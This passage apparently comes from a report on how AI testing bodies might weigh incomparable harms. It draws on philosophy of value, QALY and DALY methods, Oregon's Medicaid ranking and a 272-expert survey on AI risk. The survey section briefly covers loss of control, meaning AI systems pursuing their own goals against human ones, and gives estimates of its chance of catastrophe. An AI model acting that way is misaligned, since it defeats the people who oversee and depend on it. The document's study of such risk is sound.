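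Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. A long series of hospital attacks could run from one that lasts a minute to one that lasts months and kills hundreds of people. The mildest is clearly less bad than the biased hiring, and the most severe is clearly worse. If every attack must be worse than the hiring, less bad or exactly as bad, the answer has to change at some point in the series. It is hard to believe that one more minute without computers could make that difference.

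### Three readings of the result

Raz accepted the argument's conclusion that the two things are incomparable and that reason doesn't rank them, so a person who picks either one makes no mistake. He also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something properly. On this view, someone who would put a price on a month away from their spouse has misunderstood what companionship is. People who object to any exchange rate between equal treatment and money may think something similar, but a testing body has to divide its hours whether or not it approves of the comparison.

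Chang accepts the argument's conclusion but thinks the two things can still be compared. If we make the hospital attack milder in one respect, a little at a time, it eventually becomes clearly less bad than the biased hiring, and therefore comparable with it. Chang finds it implausible that a small change in one respect could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so every attack in the series should be comparable with the hiring, including the original. Since the original is not worse, less bad or equally bad, there must be a fourth relation, which Chang calls being *on a par*. Chang therefore reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation.

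Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is vague and that the series in Chang's argument relies on this vagueness. The reasoning resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no sand. The objection seems serious, since Chang's argument has many small steps that each look harmless.

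The moral philosopher John Broome thinks vagueness explains the whole phenomenon. A man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. "Worse" may be vague in the same way, with several reasonable precise meanings. The hospital attack is worse under some of them and the biased hiring under others, and no further fact makes one meaning correct. On this reading, the harms are not strictly incomparable, because each precise meaning gives a definite ranking. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the small-improvement argument can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from true incomparability.

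Broome once argued, more ambitiously, that vagueness and incomparability can't exist together. That argument relied on a principle that Broome now admits has exceptions. In a chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, Broome rests the case for vagueness mainly on how well it explains people's choices.

In the same volume, Chang replies that people can settle a vague question by decree. A barber can end an argument about baldness by declaring that fewer than a certain number of hairs counts as bald, but a minister who declares that hospital attacks are worse than biased hiring leaves the question as open as before. A defender of vagueness could answer that people keep arguing in the second case only because much more depends on the word "worse" than on "bald". Chang's point still counts against any testing body that hopes to settle its priorities by definition.

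These readings have different implications for disagreement. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two things are on a par when it is equally rational to prefer either one. If the two harms are on a par, the minister and the lawyer can disagree without either being wrong. If the harms are incomparable, both people are mistaken in thinking that one is worse.

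### Does every budget imply an exchange rate?

An economist might object that a testing body has to divide its hours somehow, and any division seems to imply how bad each harm is relative to the others. Suppose the body has 500 hours. It expects that spending them on cyber misuse would prevent two hospital attacks like the one above, and that spending them on discrimination would prevent 50,000 biased rejections. If it chooses cyber misuse, it has treated one attack as at least as bad as 25,000 rejections. The economist would conclude that the harms must have had a common scale all along.

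The economist is right that such choices can be checked against each other. Suppose a second team in the same body also has 500 hours, which could prevent either two attacks or 10,000 rejections. It chooses to prevent the rejections, and so treats an attack as no worse than 5,000 rejections. Between them, the teams prevent two attacks and 10,000 rejections. If each had made the opposite choice, they would have prevented two attacks and 50,000 rejections. The body has let 40,000 more people suffer discrimination without preventing any more attacks, which is a mistake no matter how hospital attacks compare with biased hiring.

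This check is valuable, and a testing body that refuses on principle to look at implied rates loses it. But the check works only if the estimates of what testing prevents are reasonable, and they are usually much less reliable than the figures in the example.

Making such a choice does not show that the harms were commensurable all along. Choosing the two attacks over the 50,000 rejections sets only a lower limit of 25,000 rejections per attack, and the rate could as easily be 100,000 or a million. More choices would narrow the range. A body that made thousands of consistent, finely graded choices would act as if it had an exact rate, and it might as well publish the figure. But it would have adopted that rate as a policy. The figure would describe the body's behaviour, and the harms themselves could still be incomparable.

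The choices also need not express a judgement of value. If the UK institute had moved cyber testers to discrimination during its 17 days without new models, an economist inferring its priorities from the hours spent might have wrongly concluded that it suddenly cared more about bias. Staff skills, secrecy and the work of other organisations also affect a budget without reflecting how much an institute cares about each harm.

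Broome points out that rationality doesn't require a person to believe one option is worse before choosing, so even a free choice between two harms may not reflect such a belief. The donkey in the old philosophical story, which starves because it can't decide between two piles of hay, is irrational. A testing body that chose by tossing a coin would also have an implied rate between the harms, but nobody could infer its values from that rate.

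Finally, an implied rate may be a bad one. If a government ignored discrimination out of prejudice, its budget would imply a rate, but the government couldn't use that rate to justify the budget. The same is true of rates people write down without noticing, as when *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) illustrates its top level of severity with either one death or more than $10 million of damage. Working out the rate is useful because people can then ask whether they would defend it.

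### Choosing when the ranking has gaps

Standard theories of rational choice require choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative. If two options are incomparable and each is better than all the others, no option meets that requirement. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker requirement, that no alternative be better than the chosen option.

Suppose a testing body is considering three plans that take the same number of hours. The full cyber plan tests all the leading models for cyber misuse. The reduced cyber plan tests only half of them. The discrimination plan studies biased hiring tools. The full cyber plan is better than the reduced one, so Sen's rule excludes the reduced plan. The discrimination plan is incomparable with both cyber plans, so the rule permits either it or the full cyber plan. The rule can therefore narrow the options without an exchange rate between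 the two harms, but it doesn't settle which harm to work on.

Chang thinks the rule is too permissive, because a choice is justified only by some positive relation between the options, not just by the absence of a better one. The body could justify choosing either plan if the two were on a par, but it couldn't justify any choice if they were incomparable. That seems too strict for an organisation that has to assign its staff before philosophers settle the question.

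A more practical difficulty arises when the body makes several choices in sequence. In January it turns down the full cyber plan and picks the discrimination plan, which the rule allows. In June a new director drops the discrimination plan for the reduced cyber plan, and the rule allows that too, because neither plan is better than the other. The body now has the reduced cyber plan when it could have had the full one. If it then pays extra to test the remaining models, it will have paid for a plan it could have had in January at no extra cost.

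The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh replies that constant switching can defeat the purpose of either choice. A career succeeds only if a person sticks with it for a while. Testing programmes are similar, since a team that has spent months building mock networks or recruiting participants gets little from that work if it stops halfway. Edward McClennen advises making a plan and sticking to it, though critics ask why it should be irrational to reconsider. Chang suggests that choosing between options on a par can be a commitment, which creates a new reason to continue. Broome answers that people often drift into a decision without committing to it, and committees presumably do so at least as often.

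Broome's own solution depends on treating the difficulty as vagueness. On any precise meaning of "better", either the full cyber plan is better than the discrimination plan or the discrimination plan is better than the reduced cyber plan. At least one of the two decisions was therefore wrong, even if nothing determines which. The mistake may have been the January decision, in which case moving to the reduced cyber plan in June was a late and partial correction, so Broome doesn't conclude that the new director should have stuck with discrimination.

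Many managers would deal with an unranked pair by taking the cheaper option. Andersson and Herlitz show that tie-breakers like this can lead to circular choices. Suppose the reduced cyber plan is the cheapest, the discrimination plan costs more and the full cyber plan costs the most. Comparing two plans at a time, a testing body would choose the reduced cyber plan over the discrimination plan because it is cheaper, the discrimination plan over the full cyber plan for the same reason, and the full cyber plan over the reduced one because it is better. Its final choice would depend on the order in which it compared them. If it considered all three at once, it would rule out the reduced cyber plan because the full one is better, then choose the discrimination plan on cost. A testing body can avoid much of this trouble by considering its options together, and by reviewing the options it has already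 rejected before it switches plans.

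## How health economics built a common scale: QALYs, DALYs and their critics

Health services face a similar problem, because one budget has to pay for hip replacements, cancer drugs and depression treatment, which help different people in different ways. Since about 1970, health economists have built units to add up and compare such benefits. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures health gained, and officials mostly use it to judge whether a treatment is worth its price. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures health lost, and researchers mostly use it to compare the damage that different diseases do.

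QALYs and DALYs both start from a year of life and count a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy one, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing that fraction.

### Building a QALY

Nobody can observe how much worse a year with severe arthritis is than a healthy year, so economists ask people to make hypothetical choices. In the *time trade-off*, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks someone to compare living in it for ten years and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. If someone judges seven healthy years to be as good as ten years with severe arthritis, severe arthritis scores 7/10, or 0.7.

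The *standard gamble* uses a risk of death instead of a shorter life. The person can stay in the health state for certain, or take a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills immediately. Suppose they find the two options equally good when p is 0.8. Full health counts as 1 and death as 0, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the health state must also score 0.8.

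The same person could easily give both answers, because many people are reluctant to risk immediate death. The score therefore depends partly on which question is asked. The time trade-off also assumes that someone who would give up three years out of ten would give up six out of twenty, which isn't always true.

QALYs are calculated by multiplying years of life by the score. Suppose a patient has ten years to live at a score of 0.7, and a drug would raise the score to 0.9 and add two years of life. The patient can expect 10 × 0.7 = 7 QALYs without the drug and 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 with it, a gain of 3.8. If the drug costs £95,000 more than existing treatment, the health service pays £25,000 for each QALY gained.

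A quality score of 0.7, unlike a severity score from 1 to 5, records a specific trade that somebody said they would accept, such as living seven years in full health instead of ten in the state being scored. Its zero also has a fixed meaning, which is death, and some states score below zero because people consider them worse than death.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, uses a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, rather than interviewing every patient this way. Patients report on their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and NICE looks up the score that members of the public gave to that combination of answers. In 2026 it switched to a newer version of the questionnaire and a new table of scores, which can make a medicine better or worse value even though its effects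 haven't changed. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on behalf of the drug industry that the switch could restrict access to medicines that improve life without extending it.

### Building a DALY

The number of DALYs a disease causes is the sum of years of life lost and years lived with disability. Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the years each person could still have expected to live. Years lived with disability are the number of people with the condition multiplied by how long they have it and by a *disability weight*. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as great as death, the reverse of a QALY score.

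Suppose one disease kills 150 people, each 30 years early, and another blinds 500 people for 30 years. The fatal disease causes 150 × 30 = 4,500 DALYs. The Global Burden of Disease Study, the international project for which researchers invented the DALY, gave blindness a weight of 0.195 in its 2010 round, so the second disease causes 500 × 30 × 0.195 = 2,925 DALYs, and the fatal disease is worse. But the World Health Organization's 2004 update had used a weight of 0.60. With that weight, the second disease causes 9,000 DALYs and is twice as bad as the fatal one, although it blinds the same number of people for just as long.

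### Where the disability weights came from

To set the weights published in 1996, the project's researchers asked a small group of health professionals to judge 483 consequences of disease and injury. The main method was the *person trade-off*. A panel member might choose between a programme that gives 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life and one that gives an extra year to some larger number of blind people. If the member judged the programmes equally good when the second helped 2,500 blind people, a year of life with blindness was worth 1,000/2,500 = 0.4 of a healthy year, and the weight for blindness was 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

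A second question compared the extra year of life for 1,000 healthy people with a programme that gave blind people their sight for a year. At a weight of 0.6, the two are equally good if the programme helps about 1,667 blind people, since 1,667 × 0.6 is about 1,000. Panel members whose two answers implied different weights had to revise their answers until the weights matched.

*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) reports the surveys for the 2010 round, which asked far more people a much simpler question. Respondents were given everyday-language descriptions of two imaginary people and asked which was healthier. The household surveys covered 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people took part online.

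The researchers turned the answers into numbers by looking at how often people agreed. Two states are probably far apart if nearly everyone thinks the same person is healthier, and close together if opinion splits evenly. A statistical model found the positions for 220 states that best fitted almost 380,000 answers. This gave the order of the states and the distances between them, but not how any of them compared with death. For that, the researchers asked some of the online participants to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness.

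Acute schizophrenia received the highest weight, 0.756, and mild anaemia one of the lowest, 0.005. People in different cultures judged disability more similarly than many critics had expected. The results from each survey correlated with the combined results at 0.9 or more, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

That agreement is impressive, but it only covers who is healthier. The household surveys didn't include the questions about death, and Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries would trade illness against death in the same way. The weight given to illness relative to death is based on answers from volunteers in an online survey in which 93% of participants had been through higher education.

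Some weights also look odd. Mild but chronic neck pain was weighted at 0.101, about twice as bad as a treated spinal cord injury below the neck, at 0.047. Participants had read only a brief description of each state, and the researchers suspect that profound hearing loss scored just 0.031 because its description didn't mention anxiety or depression. Salomon (2015) later updated the weights by adding surveys from four European countries.

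The 2010 round also dropped two adjustments from the original DALY. One was *age weighting*, under which a year lived at 25 counted for about 1.5 and a year lived at 5 or at 70 for about 0.7, on the grounds that other people depend most on young and middle-aged adults. The other was *discounting*, which reduced the value of future years by 3% a year, as economists do with future money. Discounting shrank the 80 years a newborn loses by dying to about 30, and the 50 years a 30-year-old loses to about 26, so the newborn's death counted as 17% worse than the 30-year-old's instead of 60% worse.

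The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson had criticised both age weighting and discounting in 1997. A year of pain is just as painful in 2040 as now, and a year of a child's life isn't obviously worth less than a year of an adult's. After consulting philosophers and economists, the project's leaders decided that the DALY should measure how much health people had lost, and that anyone who wanted to favour certain ages or the near future could do so separately. Governments may still have good reasons to discount when they compare spending plans, which is a different task from measuring lost health.

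### Do these units undervalue disabled people?

In 1987 the British philosopher John Harris argued that QALYs put disabled people in "double jeopardy". Suppose two people have the same treatable pneumonia, and each would live another 20 years if cured. One uses a wheelchair and has a quality score of 0.7, while the other has a score of 1. Saving the first gains 14 QALYs and saving the second gains 20, so the person who already has the misfortune of a disability also gets lower priority for lifesaving treatment.

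Defenders of QALYs reply that bodies like NICE compare treatments and don't choose between patients in a ward. This is true, but it only partly answers the objection. If a disease leaves people permanently disabled with a score of 0.5, a drug that gives them ten more years produces 5 QALYs, half as many as if it gave ten years to people in full health.

A better reply, proposed by the Norwegian health economist Erik Nord and others, is to give every added year of life the same value, whatever the patient's disability. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, now reports such "equal-value life years" alongside QALYs. But the new measure ignores quality of life during the added years, so a drug that gives patients ten more years in constant pain would score the same as one that gives them ten more years without it. That is a good reason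 to report both measures.

Trude Arnesen and Nord found a deeper form of the problem in the 1996 person trade-offs. A panel member could reasonably believe both that blind and sighted people have an equal claim to another year of life and that restoring sight is valuable. The first belief implies a weight of 0 for blindness, while the second implies a weight above 0. Panel members had to reconcile their answers, so anyone who held both beliefs had to give one up.

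No choice of weight can value an extra year of life equally for blind and sighted people and also give credit for restoring sight. If saving a blind person for a year counts as 1 and restoring their sight for that year counts as another 0.2, doing both is worth 1.2. Saving a sighted person for a year is worth only 1, although the result in both cases is one sighted person living for a year. Equal-value life years avoid this contradiction only by counting longer life and better health under different rules, so the scale is no longer fully common to both.

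The Global Burden of Disease researchers now say that a disability weight measures loss of health, not the worth of a person's life, and the question "who is healthier?" fits that definition. This is a good answer when researchers are only describing how much illness there is. It fails when a government ranks programmes by the DALYs they avert and subtracts the disability that survivors will live with, because a blind person's life then counts for less again.

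### Does it matter who gains?

QALYs and DALYs add up health without regard to who has it. Ten QALYs count the same whether one dying patient gains them all or a hundred fairly healthy people gain a tenth of a QALY each. Anand and Hanson also criticised the DALY for ignoring people's circumstances. A broken leg may do far more harm to a farm labourer without sick pay than to an office worker who has it.

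The project's founders considered this blindness fair because it meant that a rich person's broken leg could never count for more than a poor person's. That rule is sound for describing illness, but it is harder to defend when a government is deciding whom to help, since the labourer may need the help more.

NICE's solution is to keep the QALY but give more weight to severe conditions. Since 2022 it has multiplied the QALYs gained in these conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much future health patients stand to lose under existing treatment. The higher weight applies if they lose at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95% of the QALYs they could otherwise expect. Suppose people of a certain age would normally expect 20 QALYs, but those with a particular cancer can expect only 1.5 under existing treatment. They lose 18.5, so a drug that gains them 2 QALYs counts as gaining 3.4.

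NICE can also accept a higher price when a disease involves significant health inequalities, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, and it applies a limit of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases. These adjustments answer much of the objection, but they also show that people can't use the scale to decide what is fair, because somebody had to choose a severity weight of 1.7 instead of 1.5 or 3.

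How much to pay for an ordinary QALY is also a choice. For more than twenty years, NICE's standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine generally had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY, that committees weighed other factors such as uncertainty if it fell within the range, and that anything above £30,000 was not cost-effective. The range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026. The government had announced the increase as part of a pharmaceutical trade deal with the United States, according to *Benchmarking the UK’s cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026), published by the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI.

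NICE expected the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. In November 2026 the industry estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Neither figure includes the patients who lose out when money goes to new drugs. Researchers at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service gained a QALY for roughly every £13,000 it spent on existing care. If that is still about right, a medicine at the top of the new range displaces more than two QALYs for each one it provides.

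NICE holds that an elected government should decide how much to spend overall. That is reasonable, but it means the best-known exchange rate in health policy now reflects a trade negotiation more than any measurement of health.

### What the scale leaves out

People can lose their jobs, their independence or the chance to have children through illness, and a measure of health captures these losses poorly. The disability weight for infertility fell from 0.18 in the older list to 0.011 or less in 2010. The researchers had asked who was healthier, and a person who can't conceive may be otherwise perfectly healthy. Many couples who want children would still find such a low weight absurd.

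Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked about health rather than overall wellbeing. They argue that health has a special status in law and public policy, and that wellbeing depends on many things a health measure shouldn't include, such as whether a country has disability insurance. They also suggest that the narrower question helps explain why people in such different places agreed. A health ministry can accept a narrower measure in exchange for that agreement, because other ministries deal with income and schooling. The trade is much less attractive for anyone comparing harms that mostly lie outside health.

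### Oregon's list

Oregon made the most ambitious attempt to run a public programme on such a scale. In 1987 its legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the federal and state health programme for poorer Americans, and moved money into care for pregnant women. That December Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy, died after the state refused to cover a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, responded by pointing to the thousands of Oregonians who had no access even to basic care (Perry and Hotze, 2011, *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*).

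In 1989 Oregon's legislature agreed to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line and to pay for this partly by covering fewer treatments. A commission of eleven people, five of them doctors, would rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would then fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined the commission's methods in 1992. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces that evaluation and the federal government's response. The commission first divided the cost of each treatment by its benefit and by the number of years the benefit would last, which gives a cost per QALY. Doctors estimated how patients would fare with and without treatment, and 1,001 Oregonians rated symptoms and limitations by telephone on a scale from 0, "as bad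 as death", to 100. Surgery for chronic ear infections, for example, cost $1,500 and improved a patient's health score by 0.241 for 69 years, which comes to 16.6 QALYs at about $90 each.

The commission released its first list in May 1990, and people quickly noticed that capping a tooth ranked slightly above surgery for appendicitis, even though people can die without the surgery. The physician David Hadorn published the figures the following year. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and improved health by 0.08 for four years, or 0.32 QALYs. An appendectomy cost $5,744 and improved health by 0.97 for 48 years, or about 47 QALYs. Both came to roughly $120 per QALY.

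One explanation is that the data were bad. Few people would think a capped tooth as good as nearly four extra months of perfect health, and when a treatment is this cheap, a small error in the estimated benefit can move it hundreds of places. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the list with published economic studies and found a rank correlation of −0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The list was therefore a poor example of cost-effectiveness analysis as well as a poor guide to care.

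Better data would not have removed the problem entirely. For the price of one appendectomy, Oregon could cap 150 teeth, which would produce slightly more QALYs if the estimates were right. Most people would still save the patient with appendicitis. Hadorn called this the "rule of rescue", the strong duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. Anyone who feels this duty rejects the idea that enough small benefits must eventually outweigh a life, so more accurate estimates of dental pain wouldn't change their mind.

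The commission abandoned the formula. For its 1991 list it sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories itself, after hearing at public meetings what people valued. Treatments that prevent death and allow full recovery came first, and maternity care came second. Within each category it ranked treatments by benefit, ignoring cost. The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved pairs that looked out of place, and in the end measured benefit had little influence on a treatment's rank. According to the evaluation in Terdal's testimony, they moved more than half of the pairs by at least 25 places and almost a quarter by at least 100.

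Tengs and colleagues found that this second list, which the commissioners made using their judgement, matched published economic studies of cost-effectiveness better than the first, which they made with the formula. The second list's correlation with the studies was 0.39.

The legislature funded the first 587 lines, but Oregon needed federal permission to go ahead. On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, refused it under the Americans with Disabilities Act. His department objected that the telephone survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities", because people without a disability tend to think life with it is worse than disabled people do. The commission had acknowledged in its own report that people who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe.

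Oregon replied that the survey had a real but limited effect on the list. The department responded by citing Oregon's own analysis, in which replacing the survey scores with a constant moved more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places. Apart from the survey, the department also objected that the plan would have paid for liver transplants for people with cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused it, a distinction for which it could find no medical basis.

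The department also objected to the commissioners' use of "ability to function" as a value, because this favours people who regain independence through treatment. Applied strictly, this legal reasoning would make it hard to prefer a treatment that enables people to walk again over one that doesn't, which is the same conflict Arnesen and Nord describe.

The commission revised the list again, federal officials approved it, and the plan started in 1994. CancerNetwork reports that the state at first funded 606 of 745 lines. Many people gained coverage, although some observers credit a cigarette tax and managed care more than the list. *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services* reports that the political scientist Jonathan Oberlander and colleagues found neither widespread rationing nor savings from the ranking.

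No other state adopted Oregon's idea. The Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update* notes that the funding line has not moved since 2012. The federal government has told Oregon to phase out the list by 1 January 2027, and in January 2026 it confirmed that the state could no longer use a treatment's rank to decide coverage.

### Limits in American law

Congress has since restricted the use of QALYs nationally. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up an institute to fund research comparing treatments. It barred the institute from using a cost per QALY, or any similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of disability, as a threshold to decide which treatments are cost-effective or recommended. It also bars the health secretary from using such a threshold to decide what Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people, will cover. In 2022, when Congress allowed Medicare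 to negotiate some drug prices, it barred officials from relying on research in ways that treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. A 2024 federal regulation applied a similar principle to hospitals, insurers and state programmes that receive federal health funding.

These laws restrict how officials may use QALYs. Researchers can still calculate them, and the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review still publishes them. The underlying trade-offs also remain, because state Medicaid programmes still have fixed budgets and their spending implies some rate of exchange between one patient's health and another's. The restrictions protect disabled people from one explicit and objectionable rate, but they also make it harder to find out whether the unstated rates are any better.

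### Conditions that the AI harms lack

Health economists could build a scale, though a flawed one, largely because they kept it narrow. They compared harms within one domain and measured a single kind of good, time spent alive in better or worse health, which every patient can have more or less of. Death served as a common zero. They could also observe outcomes, because hospitals record deaths and trial patients can fill in questionnaires before and after treatment.

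The four AI harms don't belong to one domain. Cyber misuse affects health when criminals shut down a hospital, but most of its victims lose money or data. A researcher could estimate the life years lost when misinformation leads people to refuse a vaccine, but would have no obvious way to measure the damage from a false story about an election, or to define zero on a scale for that damage.

QALYs measure health, so they miss part of what is wrong with discrimination. When a model steers poorer teenagers away from diplomacy, part of the problem is that it treats two groups differently. Each QALY belongs to one person, so a total can't show a difference between people. Biased treatment can also damage someone's health, which QALYs could measure, but few people object to it mainly for that reason.

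Loss of control comes closest to fitting such a scale, because in the worst case it would kill people, and life years measure death well. But the worst case has never happened, so there are no outcomes to observe, and any total would depend almost entirely on a guessed probability.

Even with a perfect scale of harms, a testing body wouldn't know how much benefit an hour of testing brings, because an evaluation helps only if somebody acts on it. NICE doesn't have this added difficulty, because a drug acts on the patient directly and a trial can measure the result.

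In public surveys, people in Tanzania and educated volunteers online largely agreed about which of two people was healthier. That question had a fairly clear meaning, and the researchers had left out the broader idea of welfare to get consistent answers. Asking whether biased hiring is worse than a hospital attack would bring that idea back, so anyone who wants to put AI harms on one scale has to find some substitute for the agreement in the health surveys.

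## Attempts to put AI harms on one scale

Most people who catalogue AI harms don't try to rank them. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which covers both discrimination and loss of control, lists its categories alphabetically because their importance may change with time and context. That choice is defensible, but it doesn't help a testing body divide its hours. A few researchers have tried to compare the severity of different harms. In the most ambitious attempt, a large panel of experts rated every kind of AI harm against a single table of severity.

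### The survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the MIT survey in which a million deaths or $100 billion of damage counted as a catastrophe. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 completed every round.

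The researchers divided AI risk into 24 kinds. Experts rated each kind they knew about by spreading 100 percentage points across five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A table described what each level meant in ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment, privacy and democratic norms. The experts made these estimates once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and again assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

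The researchers gave each risk a single score by numbering the severity levels from 1 to 5 and averaging them, weighting each level by its probability. In an example from *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the survey, experts put 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic, which gives an average severity of 2.55.

Three risks tied for first at 3.49: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or countries, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power scored 3.47, and false or misleading information scored 3.44. Only 0.05 points separate first from fifth, so the order within the top five means very little. The estimated chance of catastrophe varied more, from 21.5% for dangerous capabilities to 12.8% for false information, though the margins of error for even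 these two estimates overlap slightly.

Some of the 24 risks are causes of harm more than harms themselves. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushed out a model that then helped criminals shut down a power grid, the blackout could count towards all three of the risks tied for first place. Adding the scores together would therefore count some damage several times.

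The categories also fit the four harm areas only loosely:

| Harm area | Closest risk in the survey | Experts who knew the field | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 100 | Outside the top five | More than 5% | 5–10% |
| **Misinformation** | False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
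| **Cyber misuse** | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Loss of control** | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 125 | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

The 21% figure for cyber misuse also covers biological weapons and autonomous drones, so we can't tell how much of it comes from hacking. The category closest to misinformation leaves out deliberate disinformation and the breakdown of shared facts.

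Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these numbers. Their experts know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. Nearly four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. Experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no past cases to judge from. In their comments on loss of control, some argued that AI systems have no goals of their own, while others expected harm that could quickly become catastrophic, so an average of 17% may reflect the views of almost no one on the panel.

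The survey also had no question about how easy each risk would be to reduce, so it can help identify the worst harm but is much less useful for deciding where to spend the next hour of testing.

### A harm without a column

At the end, all the experts saw the full list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Overreliance on AI, which includes becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot and trusting one in a medical emergency, came eighth, although it had ranked twentieth for severity.

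Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their own fields, or may have cared about something the severity table didn't capture. The second explanation seems plausible. The survey's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker friendships, but none of the table's ten areas covers either. A Microsoft worksheet for rating a product's harms has rows for emotional distress and loss of dignity. If the researchers had added a similar column, overreliance might have ranked a good deal higher without any expert changing their mind about it.

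The same thing happened more clearly with the welfare of AI systems, one of the 24 risks. The table had no column for harm to an AI system, so the researchers told experts to adapt the one on human rights. Experts found this difficult, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts. They warn readers not to read the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

### The exchange rates inside the severity table

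The ten columns come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out CSET's framework for sorting reports of AI harm. The framework counts an event as AI harm only if there is an identifiable victim, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and what the victim suffered. It separates tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible ones, such as biased treatment and violations of privacy. It helps people keep consistent records without having to decide how much bias is as bad as an injury.

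That decision came with the severity levels, which the survey team adapted from CSET's work and from scales by Simon Mylius, who co-wrote the survey. When a row of the table lists a number of deaths beside a dollar amount, a reader can calculate an exchange rate between the two.

| Boundary in the table | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of "substantial" | 1 casualty | $1 million | $1 million |
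| Top of "substantial" | 99 casualties | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million deaths | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Governments already use a figure for this purpose, the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, not on the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2024. It is 137 times the rate at the threshold for catastrophe and about 14 times the rate for substantial harm, though the second comparison is rougher because casualties can include people who are injured and survive. The standards document's example of its highest severity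 level, one death or $10 million of damage, is much closer to the official figure.

Under the survey's table, an attack on banks that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic, while an accident that killed 900,000 people would only be severe, unless it also did enough damage of another kind. At the Department of Transportation's rate, those deaths would amount to a loss of more than $12 trillion. The table therefore gives higher ratings, relative to deadly harms, to harms that are mostly financial, which probably raises the rating of cyber misuse more than those of the other three.

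Nobody seems to have chosen these rates. In an early version of the table, catastrophic losses started at $10 billion, which implied $10,000 a death. Six experts who tested the survey found the $10 billion threshold too low, partly because some harms already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but kept the number of deaths the same, which made each death equivalent to ten times as much money. The change also left a gap in the table, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

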